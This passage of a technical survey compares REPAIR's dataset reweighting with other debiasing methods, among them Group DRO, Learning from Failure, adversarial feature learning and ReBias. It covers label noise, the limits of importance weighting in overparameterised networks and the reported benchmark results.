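A mislabelled example usually has a high loss because its features match the correct class rather than its recorded label. REPAIR therefore tends to raise its weight. Suppose annotators mislabel a random 2% of the 1,000 red and green digits. The colour then conflicts with the recorded label in 68 images. Of these, 49 are correctly labelled but have an unusual colour for their digit, and 19 have the usual colour but are mislabelled. An estimator that uses only colour cannot distinguish the two groups.

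Once B has reached 0, the 68 images have half of the total weight, so about 14% of the weight is on wrong labels, compared with 2% before. A stronger shortcut increases this share. If colour matched the true digit in 99% of the images, about 20 of the 30 conflicting images would be mislabelled, and a third of the total weight would be on wrong labels.

Real networks also have difficulty telling bias-conflicting examples from mislabelled ones. Nam and colleagues compared the late learning of bias-conflicting examples with earlier findings that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late. Research on data pruning, which tries to shrink a dataset without harming the models trained on it, makes use of this late learning. In *Data Pruning* (2026), a score based on the size of a network's errors did about as well on two image datasets as an ideal ranking that discards the mislabelled examples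 first, so large errors were evidently a good sign of a wrong label.

*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) warns that methods which keep only difficult examples work poorly on noisy data. Its score combines an example's difficulty with how much the network's predictions for it vary during training. When this score was used to remove 10% of a dataset containing some wrong labels, nearly all the removed examples were mislabelled, and networks trained on the rest outperformed networks trained on the full dataset. They still did so when 70% was removed.

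A user of REPAIR might therefore clean the labels first, but a cleaning method that discards hard examples may also discard the bias-conflicting ones. A safer check would compare a classifier given only the cue with one given the whole image, using images that neither was trained on. If a red three is labelled "eight", both classifiers will probably predict three, so the label is worth rechecking. If a green three is labelled correctly, the colour classifier will predict eight, but the whole-image classifier may predict three. The check becomes unreliable when the shortcut is very strong, because the whole-image classifier will then rely on colour too.

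Le Bras and colleagues report a more encouraging result from an artificial dataset, in which AFLite removed most of the examples whose labels they had deliberately flipped. However, they had flipped labels among the points with an artificial cue, which ordinary annotation mistakes lack. If the cue agreed with the flipped labels, these points were easy to predict, and a filter that removes easy examples would find them.

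One SNLI example that their filter kept pairs "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with "A man giving a speech". It is labelled neutral, meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but many readers would say that it follows. This fits Phang and colleagues' finding that annotators had agreed less often about the examples that AFLite kept.

Training only on hard examples may also work poorly, even when their labels are correct. When *Data Pruning* removed nearly all of the training data, keeping a random selection produced better networks than selecting examples by any of the scores, which suggests that a very small training set needs easy examples too. These tests may favour random selection because they used ordinary test data, on which any shortcut would still work. They are still a reason for caution about the smallest of REPAIR's selections.

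### Whether the network responds to the weights

Multiplying an example's loss by its weight affects what a network learns when the network has to make some errors, because the weights determine which errors matter most. But many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough adjustable parameters to classify every training example correctly. Such a network doesn't have to accept errors on some examples to avoid errors on others, so weighting may not affect what it learns.

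Consider a classifier with two classes that gets every training example right. Let m_i be the margin on example i, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Training can lower the loss further by multiplying all the scores by a growing number c. When c is large, the loss on example i is about exp(−c m_i), and its weighted loss is

w_i exp(−c m_i) = exp(−c m_i + ln w_i)

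A weight of 19 instead of 1 adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the exponent, which is a big difference early in training. As c grows, 2.94 becomes negligible next to c m_i, and the examples with the smallest margins determine the boundary between the classes almost regardless of their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this effect in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with sample weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected predictions at first, but after enough training there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images classified as dogs. This held even when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks memorised the wrong labels. Penalising large network parameters restored some of the sample weights'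 influence.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. This kind of task usually takes three or four passes through the data, but the most extreme weights took over 100 to lose their influence. Byrd and Lipton's weights differed only between classes, whereas REPAIR also gives different weights to examples of the same class.

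Later work supplied proofs. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of Byrd and Lipton's observation. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.)

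Their argument is simplest for a linear model with a squared-error loss and more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Sample weights change the training steps, but training that reaches zero error always ends at the same model. Zhai and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide neural networks also end up almost the same with and without sample weights. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data closely.

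Both results assume that training continues for a very long time, and extremely wide networks may behave differently from ordinary ones. The theorem also requires every example's weight to settle at a value above zero. REPAIR's sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so its weights meet this condition if they multiply the loss. In the long run, a weight of 0.001 then has the same effect as a weight of 1.

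#### Why large networks may still prefer the shortcut

The theorems explain why weights stop mattering, but not why the resulting network would rely on the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest that networks tend to fit the data with as little memorising as possible. Suppose again that shape gives the right answer for 90% of the red and green digits. A network that goes by colour has to memorise 50 exceptions, and one that goes by shape has to memorise 100. Going by colour therefore requires less memorising, and giving the 50 exceptions a larger weight does not change this, because there are still only 50 of them.

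Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with extra noise features, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. Training finds the smallest parameters that fit the data. Their squared size grows with the number of bias-conflicting examples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses an intended cue that is noisier than the shortcut.

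Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern in CelebA. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair, weighting the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, which is usually blond men. Larger networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group. Training only a linear layer on frozen features does not help either. When they did this on Waterbirds, the error on the worst group rose from 26.6% with 90 features to at least 42.4% once there were enough features to fit all the training data.

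#### Discarding examples instead of weighting them

These objections apply less to REPAIR, because Li and Vasconcelos use the weights to decide which examples to keep. A discarded example has a weight of exactly zero, so the theorem of Zhai and colleagues does not apply. Discarding examples also changes how much a network has to memorise. If 50 bias-aligned and 50 bias-conflicting digits remain, colour fails on 50 of the 100 images and shape on about 10, so relying on shape now leaves the network less to memorise than relying on colour.

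Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to equal-sized groups, which left only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than any network trained with weights on the full data, and an average error of 11.1%. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on predictions, but weighting did not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a linear classifier when extreme feature values are common. A likely reason is that large groups contain more of the extreme examples, which strongly influence the position of the decision boundary.

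*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on two image and two text datasets. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

| Training | With the best settings | With weak regularisation and no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Weighting the groups equally | 78.4% | 66.4% |
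| Discarding until the groups are equal | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Weighting and discarding examples work almost equally well with careful tuning, but without it weighting loses 12 points and discarding loses 1.5. Idrissi and colleagues applied the weights by drawing some examples more often, rather than by changing the loss. The same caution therefore applies to drawing each mini-batch in proportion to the REPAIR weights, which eventually uses every example. Stopping early helps because the network has then trained on only part of the larger groups. For CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues estimate that their best weighted network had trained on 44% of the majority examples when training stopped.

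Tuning also requires some knowledge of the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings using validation data in which every example had a label for the misleading cue. When they chose by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell by 10.4 points with discarding examples and 17.2 with weighting them.

#### A weak cue in a large dataset

Discarding examples did poorly on one of the four datasets, MultiNLI (MNLI), a collection of sentence pairs. Words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence make the label "contradiction" more likely. Accuracy on the worst group was 67.6% with ordinary training, 68.9% with discarding, and 78.0% with a method that keeps all the data and adjusts the group weights during training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for a cue that appears in a small part of the data.

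The published counts support this. About 7% of the 206,175 training examples contain one of the negation words, so knowing whether an example has one removes only 0.04 of the label's 1.58 bits of entropy, which gives a bias score of about 0.03. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 examples, and cutting every group to that size leaves 9,126 examples, or 4% of the dataset.

REPAIR's objective requires discarding much less data than equal groups would, because B reaches 0 when the three labels are in the same proportions with and without negation. One could keep 57,498 examples of each label without negation and 1,521 of each with it, which is 86% of the dataset. However, nobody appears to have tested whether this selection would help the worst group as much. Because B is an average over the dataset, it can be tiny for a cue that still misleads a network on the few examples that contain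 it.

### Whether removing one bias improves generalisation

Even if φ is well chosen, the labels are clean and the network responds to the weighting, it may still learn another shortcut. Nam and colleagues make this point about all methods that target a particular bias, since a dataset may contain other biases that nobody has noticed.

Sample weighting can strengthen a second shortcut. Suppose the red and green digits are on lined or plain paper, and the paper matches the digit in 60% of the bias-aligned images and 90% of the bias-conflicting ones, perhaps because one careless contributor supplied most of the latter. At first the paper matches in 61.5% of all images, giving a bias score of 0.04. After REPAIR gives the bias-conflicting images half of the weight, the paper matches in 75% of the weighted data, and its bias score rises to 0.19. The bias towards colour is now zero, and nothing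 in the procedure would reveal the increased bias towards paper. Measuring the bias towards several representations before and after weighting would reveal it, provided that paper was among them.

For real videos, Li and Vasconcelos's small transfer test leaves the fifth premise open.

#### Why balancing cannot remove every spurious correlation

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that adding more representations to the list will not solve the problem. They consider language datasets, and begin from a proposal to balance every single word, so that no word makes any label more likely. Their example is a tiny training set for judging whether a phrase is positive:

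| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and may then classify "not very good" as positive because it has learned that "very good" is positive. This is the XOR pattern again, and a linear bias estimator that uses only which words are present would give the dataset a score of 0.

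One could balance pairs of words too, then groups of three, and so on. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a dataset balanced for every combination, up to the length of its longest text, contains nothing to learn. In their version of XOR, balancing the pairs means adding a copy of each input with the opposite label, so no model can learn the function. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and still leave enough of the task to learn.

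Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between datasets and models. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was filtered against existing models, and the best models scored 47% on it when it came out. Larger models soon reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take such cases as a sign that bigger models find ever subtler correlations. But the models may also have become better at the task, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

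Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is only a limited objection to REPAIR. Weighting cannot produce the empty dataset their argument ends with unless identical inputs already have different labels. If the full input determines the label, B towards the full input stays at 1 for all weights, by the proof given above. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept, in a footnote, that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They refute the hope of removing all of them, but a user who wants to weaken one known shortcut does not need to do that.

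#### When a correlation is worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that some correlations are useful knowledge. The answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on whether the context is 2019 or a television series, but without context a model should name the current president. Similarly, people are usually, but not always, happy to receive a present. A model trained on a dataset that balanced out these regularities could not make a sensible guess when the context is missing. In videos, a swimming pool is a reasonable clue to swimming when splashes hide the swimmer.

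Whether to remove a correlation therefore depends on where people will use the classifier. A classifier that recognises digits by shape with 90% accuracy is better than one that recognises them by colour, but only if colour matches the digit in less than 90% of the images they are used on. Neither the bias score nor the weights show how often colour will match the digit in those images.

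## Sample weighting compared with other ways to train a less biased classifier

REPAIR changes which examples a classifier trains on, and it needs a representation φ that captures the shortcut. Other methods adjust the sample weights while the classifier is training, or leave the data unchanged and change the features that the network learns. The methods also differ in what you need to know about the shortcut beforehand, which often determines whether you can use them.

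### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, trains a classifier to do as well as possible on its worst group of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define one group for each combination of label and misleading cue. The red and green digits have four: red threes, green threes, red eights and green eights. Let R_g(θ) be the average loss on group g, and let q_g be the weight of that group, where no weight is negative and they add up to 1. Since minimising 1 − R/H is the same as maximising R/H, the two objectives are:

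REPAIR: max over w of min over θ of R(w, θ) / H(w)

Group DRO: min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g R_g(θ)

REPAIR and Group DRO both train weights and a classifier against each other. REPAIR's classifier only estimates the bias, and Li and Vasconcelos discard it afterwards, but in Group DRO the classifier is the whole network, θ, which takes the whole image as input and is kept after training.

If Group DRO's network could use only colour, the two games would have similar outcomes. The network would do best by giving each digit a probability of 0.5, so that every group has a loss of 1 bit, and the weights would balance threes and eights within each colour. A network that can also use shape can lower the loss in all four groups by relying on shape.

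Unlike REPAIR, group DRO does not divide by the entropy of the labels, so it also favours rare classes, even when the features are useless.

For a given network, the worst possible q puts all the weight on one group. Shifting all the weight from group to group makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually. After each example from group g, they multiply q_g by exp(η ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. They then update the network with a step proportional to q_g. This takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. They prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

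Group DRO depends heavily on regularisation, because example weights hardly affect a network that fits every training example. With standard settings, accuracy on the worst group of CelebA was 41.1% for both ordinary training and Group DRO. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, it rose to 86.7% for Group DRO and fell to 37.8% for ordinary training. Stopping training early worked about as well.

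Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with fixed weights, which they applied by drawing each group equally often. They tuned all three methods by accuracy on the worst-performing group in the validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Fixed equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

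Fixed weights provide most of the benefit on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, they do slightly worse than no weights, apparently because they emphasise the smallest group too much relative to the others.

Better fixed weights might not exist if the loss is not convex. With a convex loss, some set of fixed weights always leads to Group DRO's solution. For other losses, Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two training examples and a single parameter. One setting of the parameter keeps both losses at 0.6 or below, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a setting where one of the losses is 1.0. This matters for REPAIR, which finds its weights against a linear layer with a convex loss and then uses them to train a deep network. However, the loss curves in the counterexample are invented, so they do not show how often this problem occurs in real networks.

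Group DRO requires a label for the misleading cue on every training example. REPAIR requires only φ, which a frozen network can compute without anyone looking at the images. φ can be a long vector of numbers rather than a short list of groups.

### Adversarially Reweighted Learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, play a similar game without group labels. Their aim was to help groups defined by race or sex when the law or privacy rules prevent developers from collecting that information. A second model, the adversary, looks at each example's features and label and outputs a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. The weight of example i is

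λ_i = 1 + n f(x_i, y_i) / Σ_j f(x_j, y_j)

where n is the number of examples, and the objective is

min over θ of max over f of Σ_i λ_i ℓ_i(θ)

The added 1 ensures that every example contributes to the loss, and dividing by the sum stops the adversary from raising the loss just by raising all the weights. In one dataset, the weights clustered near 1 and near 4.

REPAIR can give any example any weight. Here the weight must be a function of the features and the label, so the adversary can raise the weights of a whole region of similar examples but cannot easily single out one mislabelled example in the middle of a well-classified region. An earlier method that concentrates on the highest losses lacks this protection. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random, the noise hurt both methods. The two performed almost equally until about 20% of the labels were wrong, after which the earlier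 method got much worse.

Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets about people and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the smallest group, AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942 on Adult, where the task is to predict income, and by about 0.01 on the other two datasets. The lowest AUC of any group rose by about 0.01 on two datasets but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS, which concerns reoffending. They suggest that COMPAS has noisy labels and that its features contain too little information about race for the adversary to find the groups.

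None of this tests shortcuts, and the version they used would probably fail on the red and green digits. For small datasets they recommend a linear adversary, which adds a contribution from the features to a contribution from the label. Finding the bias-conflicting images means checking whether colour and label disagree, which is the same XOR pattern that no linear adversary can represent. A deeper adversary could represent it, but would also single out mislabelled examples more easily.

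### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased, and the other learns mainly from the examples that the biased one gets wrong. The user has to assume only that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, as colour is easier to learn than digit shape, and doesn't have to label the shortcut or choose a φ.

The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy

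GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.7 in the experiments. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore learns most from examples it already finds easy, which early in training are the bias-aligned ones.

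The other network minimises ordinary cross-entropy with the weight

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

where CE_B and CE_D are the losses of the biased network and the debiased network on the same example. If these are 3 bits and 1 bit, as they might be for a green three, the weight is 0.75. For a red three with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 bits, it is 0.2. In practice both losses are moving averages, which makes training steadier.

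Learning from Failure depends on the unusual loss used to train its biased network. On coloured digits with 99% of images bias-aligned, accuracy on unbiased test images was 50.3% with ordinary training and 74.0% with Learning from Failure. It fell to 49.9% when the biased network used ordinary cross-entropy instead. With cross-entropy, the biased network learns something about the digits as well as the colours, so its mistakes are less reliable for identifying images that conflict with the shortcut.

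Unlike REPAIR's bias estimator, the biased network never trains on the new weights, so nothing in the procedure checks whether they have removed the link between colour and digit, left some of it or reversed it. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* that this method and that of Lahoti and colleagues tend to overfit noisy examples, such as mislabelled ones.

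Nam and colleagues also built a small dataset of photographs of six actions. In all 1,941 training images the action takes place in its typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and in the 654 test images it takes place somewhere else. Accuracy was 51.9% with ordinary training and 63.0% with Learning from Failure. The gain is puzzling because the training set was designed to have hardly any bias-conflicting examples to give weight to. Perhaps the method gave more weight to images in which the setting was less obvious. Accuracy with ordinary training also varied by about six points between runs, so the true gain may be smaller or larger than eleven points.

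### Removing the cue from the features

Adversarial feature learning keeps every training example and tries to make the network's features uninformative about the cue. It usually does this with gradient reversal, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced to make features similar across two datasets. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) applied the idea to shortcuts such as colour. Its network has a feature extractor with two classifiers on top, one predicting the digit and the other predicting the colour. A layer between the extractor and the colour classifier passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) points out that no real function can do both, since its output would have to be R(z) = z and its derivative a negative multiple of the identity, but the layer is easy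 to implement in software. The colour classifier learns to predict colour as well as it can, while the extractor uses the reversed gradient to make colour harder to predict from the features. Unlike REPAIR's estimator, which predicts the label from a fixed cue, the colour classifier predicts the cue from features that change during training.

Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, replace the colour classifier with a direct estimate of mutual information. They minimise

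task loss + λ I(Z;C)

where Z is the learned features and C is the cue. The estimate comes from another network T, which sees features paired either with the cue of the same image or with a cue from a random image:

I(Z;C) ≥ max over T of { E_same[T] − log E_random[exp T] }

With gradient reversal, a colour classifier that becomes too good gives the extractor almost no gradient. Ragonesi and colleagues argue that their estimator does not have this problem, so they update it 80 times for every update of the features. After training on digits with strongly distinctive colours, accuracy on randomly coloured digits was 47.6% for ordinary training, 81.8% for *Learning Not to Learn* and 86.4% for their method. They took the 81.8% from the original publication, which reports no variation between runs, and their own result varied by about five points.

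In both approaches, removing information about colour conflicts with classifying digits correctly. In the two-digit dataset, colour and digit share 0.714 bits of information, so features that identify every digit correctly must contain at least 0.714 bits about colour, even if the network doesn't use colour. Requiring I(Z;C) = 0 would therefore rule out the perfect shape classifier as well as the colour classifier. No classifier whose predictions are independent of colour could be right on more than 55% of those images, because it would have to answer "three" equally often for red and green images, although 95% of the red ones are threes and only 5% of the green ones are. The methods work because λ lets them trade this requirement off against accuracy. Ragonesi and colleagues saw training become less stable as λ increased, and this conflict may be one reason.

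A better requirement is that the features contain no information about colour among images of the same digit, and some work on fairness uses this version. The other solution is to balance the data first. Once the weights make colour and digit independent, a perfect shape classifier satisfies I(Z;C) = 0, so sample weighting and adversarial feature learning can support each other. In *FAIR*, Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020) combined the two in a single model meant to reduce discrimination by race or gender.

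### ReBias and the attempt to reproduce it

ReBias, from Bahng and colleagues, also changes the features but needs no labels for the cue. The user instead names a family G of networks that can see little except the shortcut. For texture in photographs, these are networks that look only at small patches. For static cues in videos, they are networks that process each frame separately, so G has much the same role as REPAIR's static φ. The main network f then learns to perform the task while remaining as independent as possible of the most similar network g in that family:

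min over f of { L(f) + λ max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g) ] }

L is the classification loss. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, compares the two networks' outputs over pairs of examples. It is high when pairs that get similar outputs from g also get similar outputs from f, and with the usual choice of similarity measure it is zero only if the outputs are independent. The term with λ_g keeps g good at the task, so it keeps using the shortcut. The conflict described above also applies here, because two networks that both predict the labels well cannot have independent outputs.

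Bahng and colleagues trained a video network on ten Kinetics classes and tested it on clips of mimed actions collected by Weinzaepfel and Rogez. Their method, ReBias, raised accuracy on the mimes from 18.9% to 22.4% and on ordinary Kinetics clips from 54.5% to 55.8%. The gain is small and there are few mime clips, but those clips lack the usual scenery. On digits with coloured backgrounds, ReBias raised accuracy on unbiased images from 33.4% to 64.2% when 99.7% of the training images had the usual background colour for their digit.

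Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the published code and found a much smaller advantage:

| Training images with the usual colour | Ordinary, original | ReBias, original | Ordinary, rerun | ReBias, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |

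In the second row, ordinary training did 15 points better than in the original results, and ReBias's advantage shrank from 31 points to 13, so they are wrong to describe their results as within 1% of the original ones. They also tried weaker correlations, from 98% down to 85%, and ordinary training was slightly ahead every time. On this dataset, ReBias therefore helps only when the shortcut is almost perfect.

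Their attempt on photographs failed. The gradients exploded after one pass through the data, and changing the optimiser and the learning rate did not help. Their graphics card had room for only 16 images at a time instead of 128, and the inventors of ReBias confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. Adding up the gradients from eight small batches does not solve this, because HSIC works on pairs within a batch, and eight batches of 16 contain only 960 pairs, compared with 8,128 in a batch of 128. A network that they trained without HSIC also ended with an unbiased accuracy of 0%, which suggests another fault in their setup.

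### The methods side by side

The methods ask for quite different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What it changes | What the user must know about the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| REPAIR | Which examples are in the dataset | A representation that captures it |
| Group DRO | Group weights during training | Its value for every training example |
| Adversarially Reweighted Learning | Example weights during training | Only that features and labels reveal the disadvantaged groups |
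| Learning from Failure | Example weights during training | That it is easier to learn than the task |
| Gradient reversal, mutual information | The features | Its value for every training example |
| ReBias | The features | A kind of network that sees little else |

Nam and colleagues compared three of them with ordinary training, on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with two sets of artificial corruptions. The table shows accuracy on test sets where every label appears equally often with every colour or corruption.

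| Dataset | Bias-aligned training images | Ordinary | REPAIR | Group DRO | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 95% | 77.63 | 82.51 | 84.50 | 85.39 |
| Coloured digits | 99.5% | 35.34 | 56.40 | 59.67 | 63.39 |
| CIFAR-10, first set | 95% | 45.24 | 48.74 | 53.15 | 59.95 |
| CIFAR-10, first set | 99.5% | 17.93 | 26.26 | 29.26 | 31.66 |
| CIFAR-10, second set | 95% | 41.27 | 54.05 | 57.92 | 58.57 |
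| CIFAR-10, second set | 99.5% | 17.37 | 31.03 | 34.25 | 34.11 |

Learning from Failure performs best or ties for best in every row, although it was given the least information about the cue. Nam and colleagues gave REPAIR the exact colour of each digit or the type of corruption, and reported the result from the best of its four ways of selecting examples. They also gave Group DRO a label for the cue on every example.

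The comparison suits Learning from Failure, however, because the method assumes only that the cue is easier to learn than the target. The experiments that swapped the two had shown that colours and corruptions are easier to learn than digits and objects. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, since it needs strong regularisation and the description of the experiments mentions none. On CelebA's hair-colour task, Group DRO was slightly ahead, at 85.4% to 84.2%.

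REPAIR came third because of its low accuracy on bias-aligned images. On bias-conflicting images alone, it did about as well as Group DRO, scoring 83.3% against 83.1% for digits at 95%, and 57.3% against 57.1% at 99.5%. One test image in ten is bias-aligned, so accuracy on those images can be estimated from the overall and bias-conflicting scores. At 95% it is roughly 76% for REPAIR, 97% for Group DRO and nearly 100% for ordinary training. On the first set of corruptions, REPAIR's accuracy on bias-aligned images is about 38%, well below its 50% on bias-conflicting ones. It seems to have removed so many bias-aligned images from training that the usual combinations became the unfamiliar ones, which can easily happen with thresholding and ranking. The best score on each test may have come from a different way of selecting examples, in which case these estimates for REPAIR are somewhat too low.

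### Recent comparisons

Group DRO is still a standard baseline in comparisons of debiasing methods, but REPAIR now rarely appears in them. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) compares its method with Group DRO and six others on four image and text datasets, and reports the best average, 82.01%, over ten runs. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares its method with fifteen others, ten of which need no group labels. Neither comparison includes REPAIR. The second paper copies the other methods' results from the original publications where it can. This saves a lot of computing, but it means that differences in the results reflect both the methods and how carefully each team tuned them.

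Weak baselines have long been a problem in this field. When Ragonesi and colleagues trained an ordinary network on photographs of faces, it did significantly better than the published figure for ordinary training, so they cut the training set to 2,000 images to match that figure. Their method then performed comparably to *Learning Not to Learn*, but this comparison doesn't show how much either method would improve a well-trained ordinary network.

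*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) suggests that bias-mitigation methods may often improve very little on ordinary training. On seven datasets, with five runs each, a carefully tuned ordinary network matched or beat methods designed to treat demographic groups more equally, and no method was best on every dataset. The comparison was not quite even, because the ordinary network was chosen by one criterion and the specialised ones by another. The benchmark also concerns fairness between groups of people, where the data may not contain a strong shortcut.

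Specialised methods do help when the shortcut is strong and the test data reverse it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes a dataset in which handwriting style predicts the digit. Every method beat ordinary training by 1 to 3 points on test images with the same correlation as the training data, and by 3 to 10 points when the correlation was reversed. The two best methods were mutual information minimisation and a method that combined rebalanced data with a penalty on the statistical dependence between features and cue. The success of the combined method fits the argument for balancing the data first, although it did no better than mutual information minimisation.

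Another approach is to correct the predictions and leave the data and features unchanged. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) starts from the observation that ordinary training matches a network's probabilities to how common the label is in each group. For the red and green digits, a well-trained network effectively adds 2.94 to the score for "three" when the image is red and subtracts 2.94 when it is green, in addition to the evidence from the shape. Undoing this takes one subtraction per image, but the image's colour must be known. The paper's main test is recognising a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, where the shortcut is the tube that doctors insert to treat it. With the shortcut reversed, the ordinary network ranked a random patient with the condition above one without it only 23% of the time, far worse than guessing. Recalibration raised its overall score from 0.37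 to 0.73, the best of the methods tested. Retraining the last layer, the approach of Kirichenko and colleagues, reached 0.56.

#### Tuning with labels for the cue

Methods that train without labels for the cue usually still use them for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods by selecting the version of each with the best accuracy on the worst group, even for methods designed to work without such labels. Computing that accuracy requires knowing each validation example's group. This treats the methods equally, but it does not show how they would perform without cue labels. Idrissi and colleagues tuned by average accuracy instead and found that the difference can be large.

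A few methods avoid this. Lahoti and colleagues tuned everything by overall AUC, without using the groups. Ragonesi and colleagues chose the largest λ at which the network still fit the training data and the estimated mutual information fell. They therefore needed no unbiased validation set, but they needed the cue's value for every training example. REPAIR could use a similar rule, since one can measure the bias score of the selected examples without a test set, but a low score does not guarantee a better classifier.

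Labels may also describe a different shortcut from the one a network uses, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. Their method looks for likely shortcuts by comparing how several representations divide the examples of each class, and it improved worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks covering images, language, speech and medical scans. But worst-group accuracy depends on annotated groups, so the benchmarks cannot show whether the method also removed shortcuts that nobody had annotated.

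*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a new form of REPAIR's central idea, which is to choose a better subset of the data and then train on it in the ordinary way. It keeps only 10% of the training data. An ordinary network trained on that 10% had the best worst-group accuracy on three of four image datasets, ahead of some methods that use group labels. On Waterbirds, a method that uses labels to balance the groups was slightly better.

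## Filtering and redesigning benchmarks to reduce the bias

Ignoring a shortcut does not improve a classifier's score on an ordinary test, so evaluating better training methods requires tests that a classifier cannot solve with shortcuts. Researchers can build these tests by selecting classes or examples from an existing dataset, or by collecting new data.

### Choosing the classes

In RESOUND, Li and colleagues looked for small sets of classes that static features cannot easily tell apart. They measured the bias of each class c by training a classifier to separate it from the other classes in the set and comparing its average precision, M_c, with chance:

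L_c = log( M_c / M_rnd )

They then searched for the three classes with the lowest total. In ActivityNet these were "hanging wallpaper", "installing carpet" and "painting", which all involve people decorating rooms.

The three classes in UCF101 with the least object bias scored 0.55, compared with an average of 1.08 for three classes chosen at random. These scores correspond to accuracies of 58% and 98%, where guessing gives 33%. In HMDB51, the search found classes with a bias of 0.00. Luck explains some of these low scores, because the lowest of many thousands tends to be an underestimate, but it can hardly explain a difference of 40 percentage points in UCF101.

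Trying every combination of classes becomes impractical as the sets get larger. UCF101 has 166,650 sets of three classes but about 19 trillion sets of ten. A dataset with three classes is also too narrow to be much use as a benchmark. Li and colleagues described the experiment as a test of feasibility.

### Diving48

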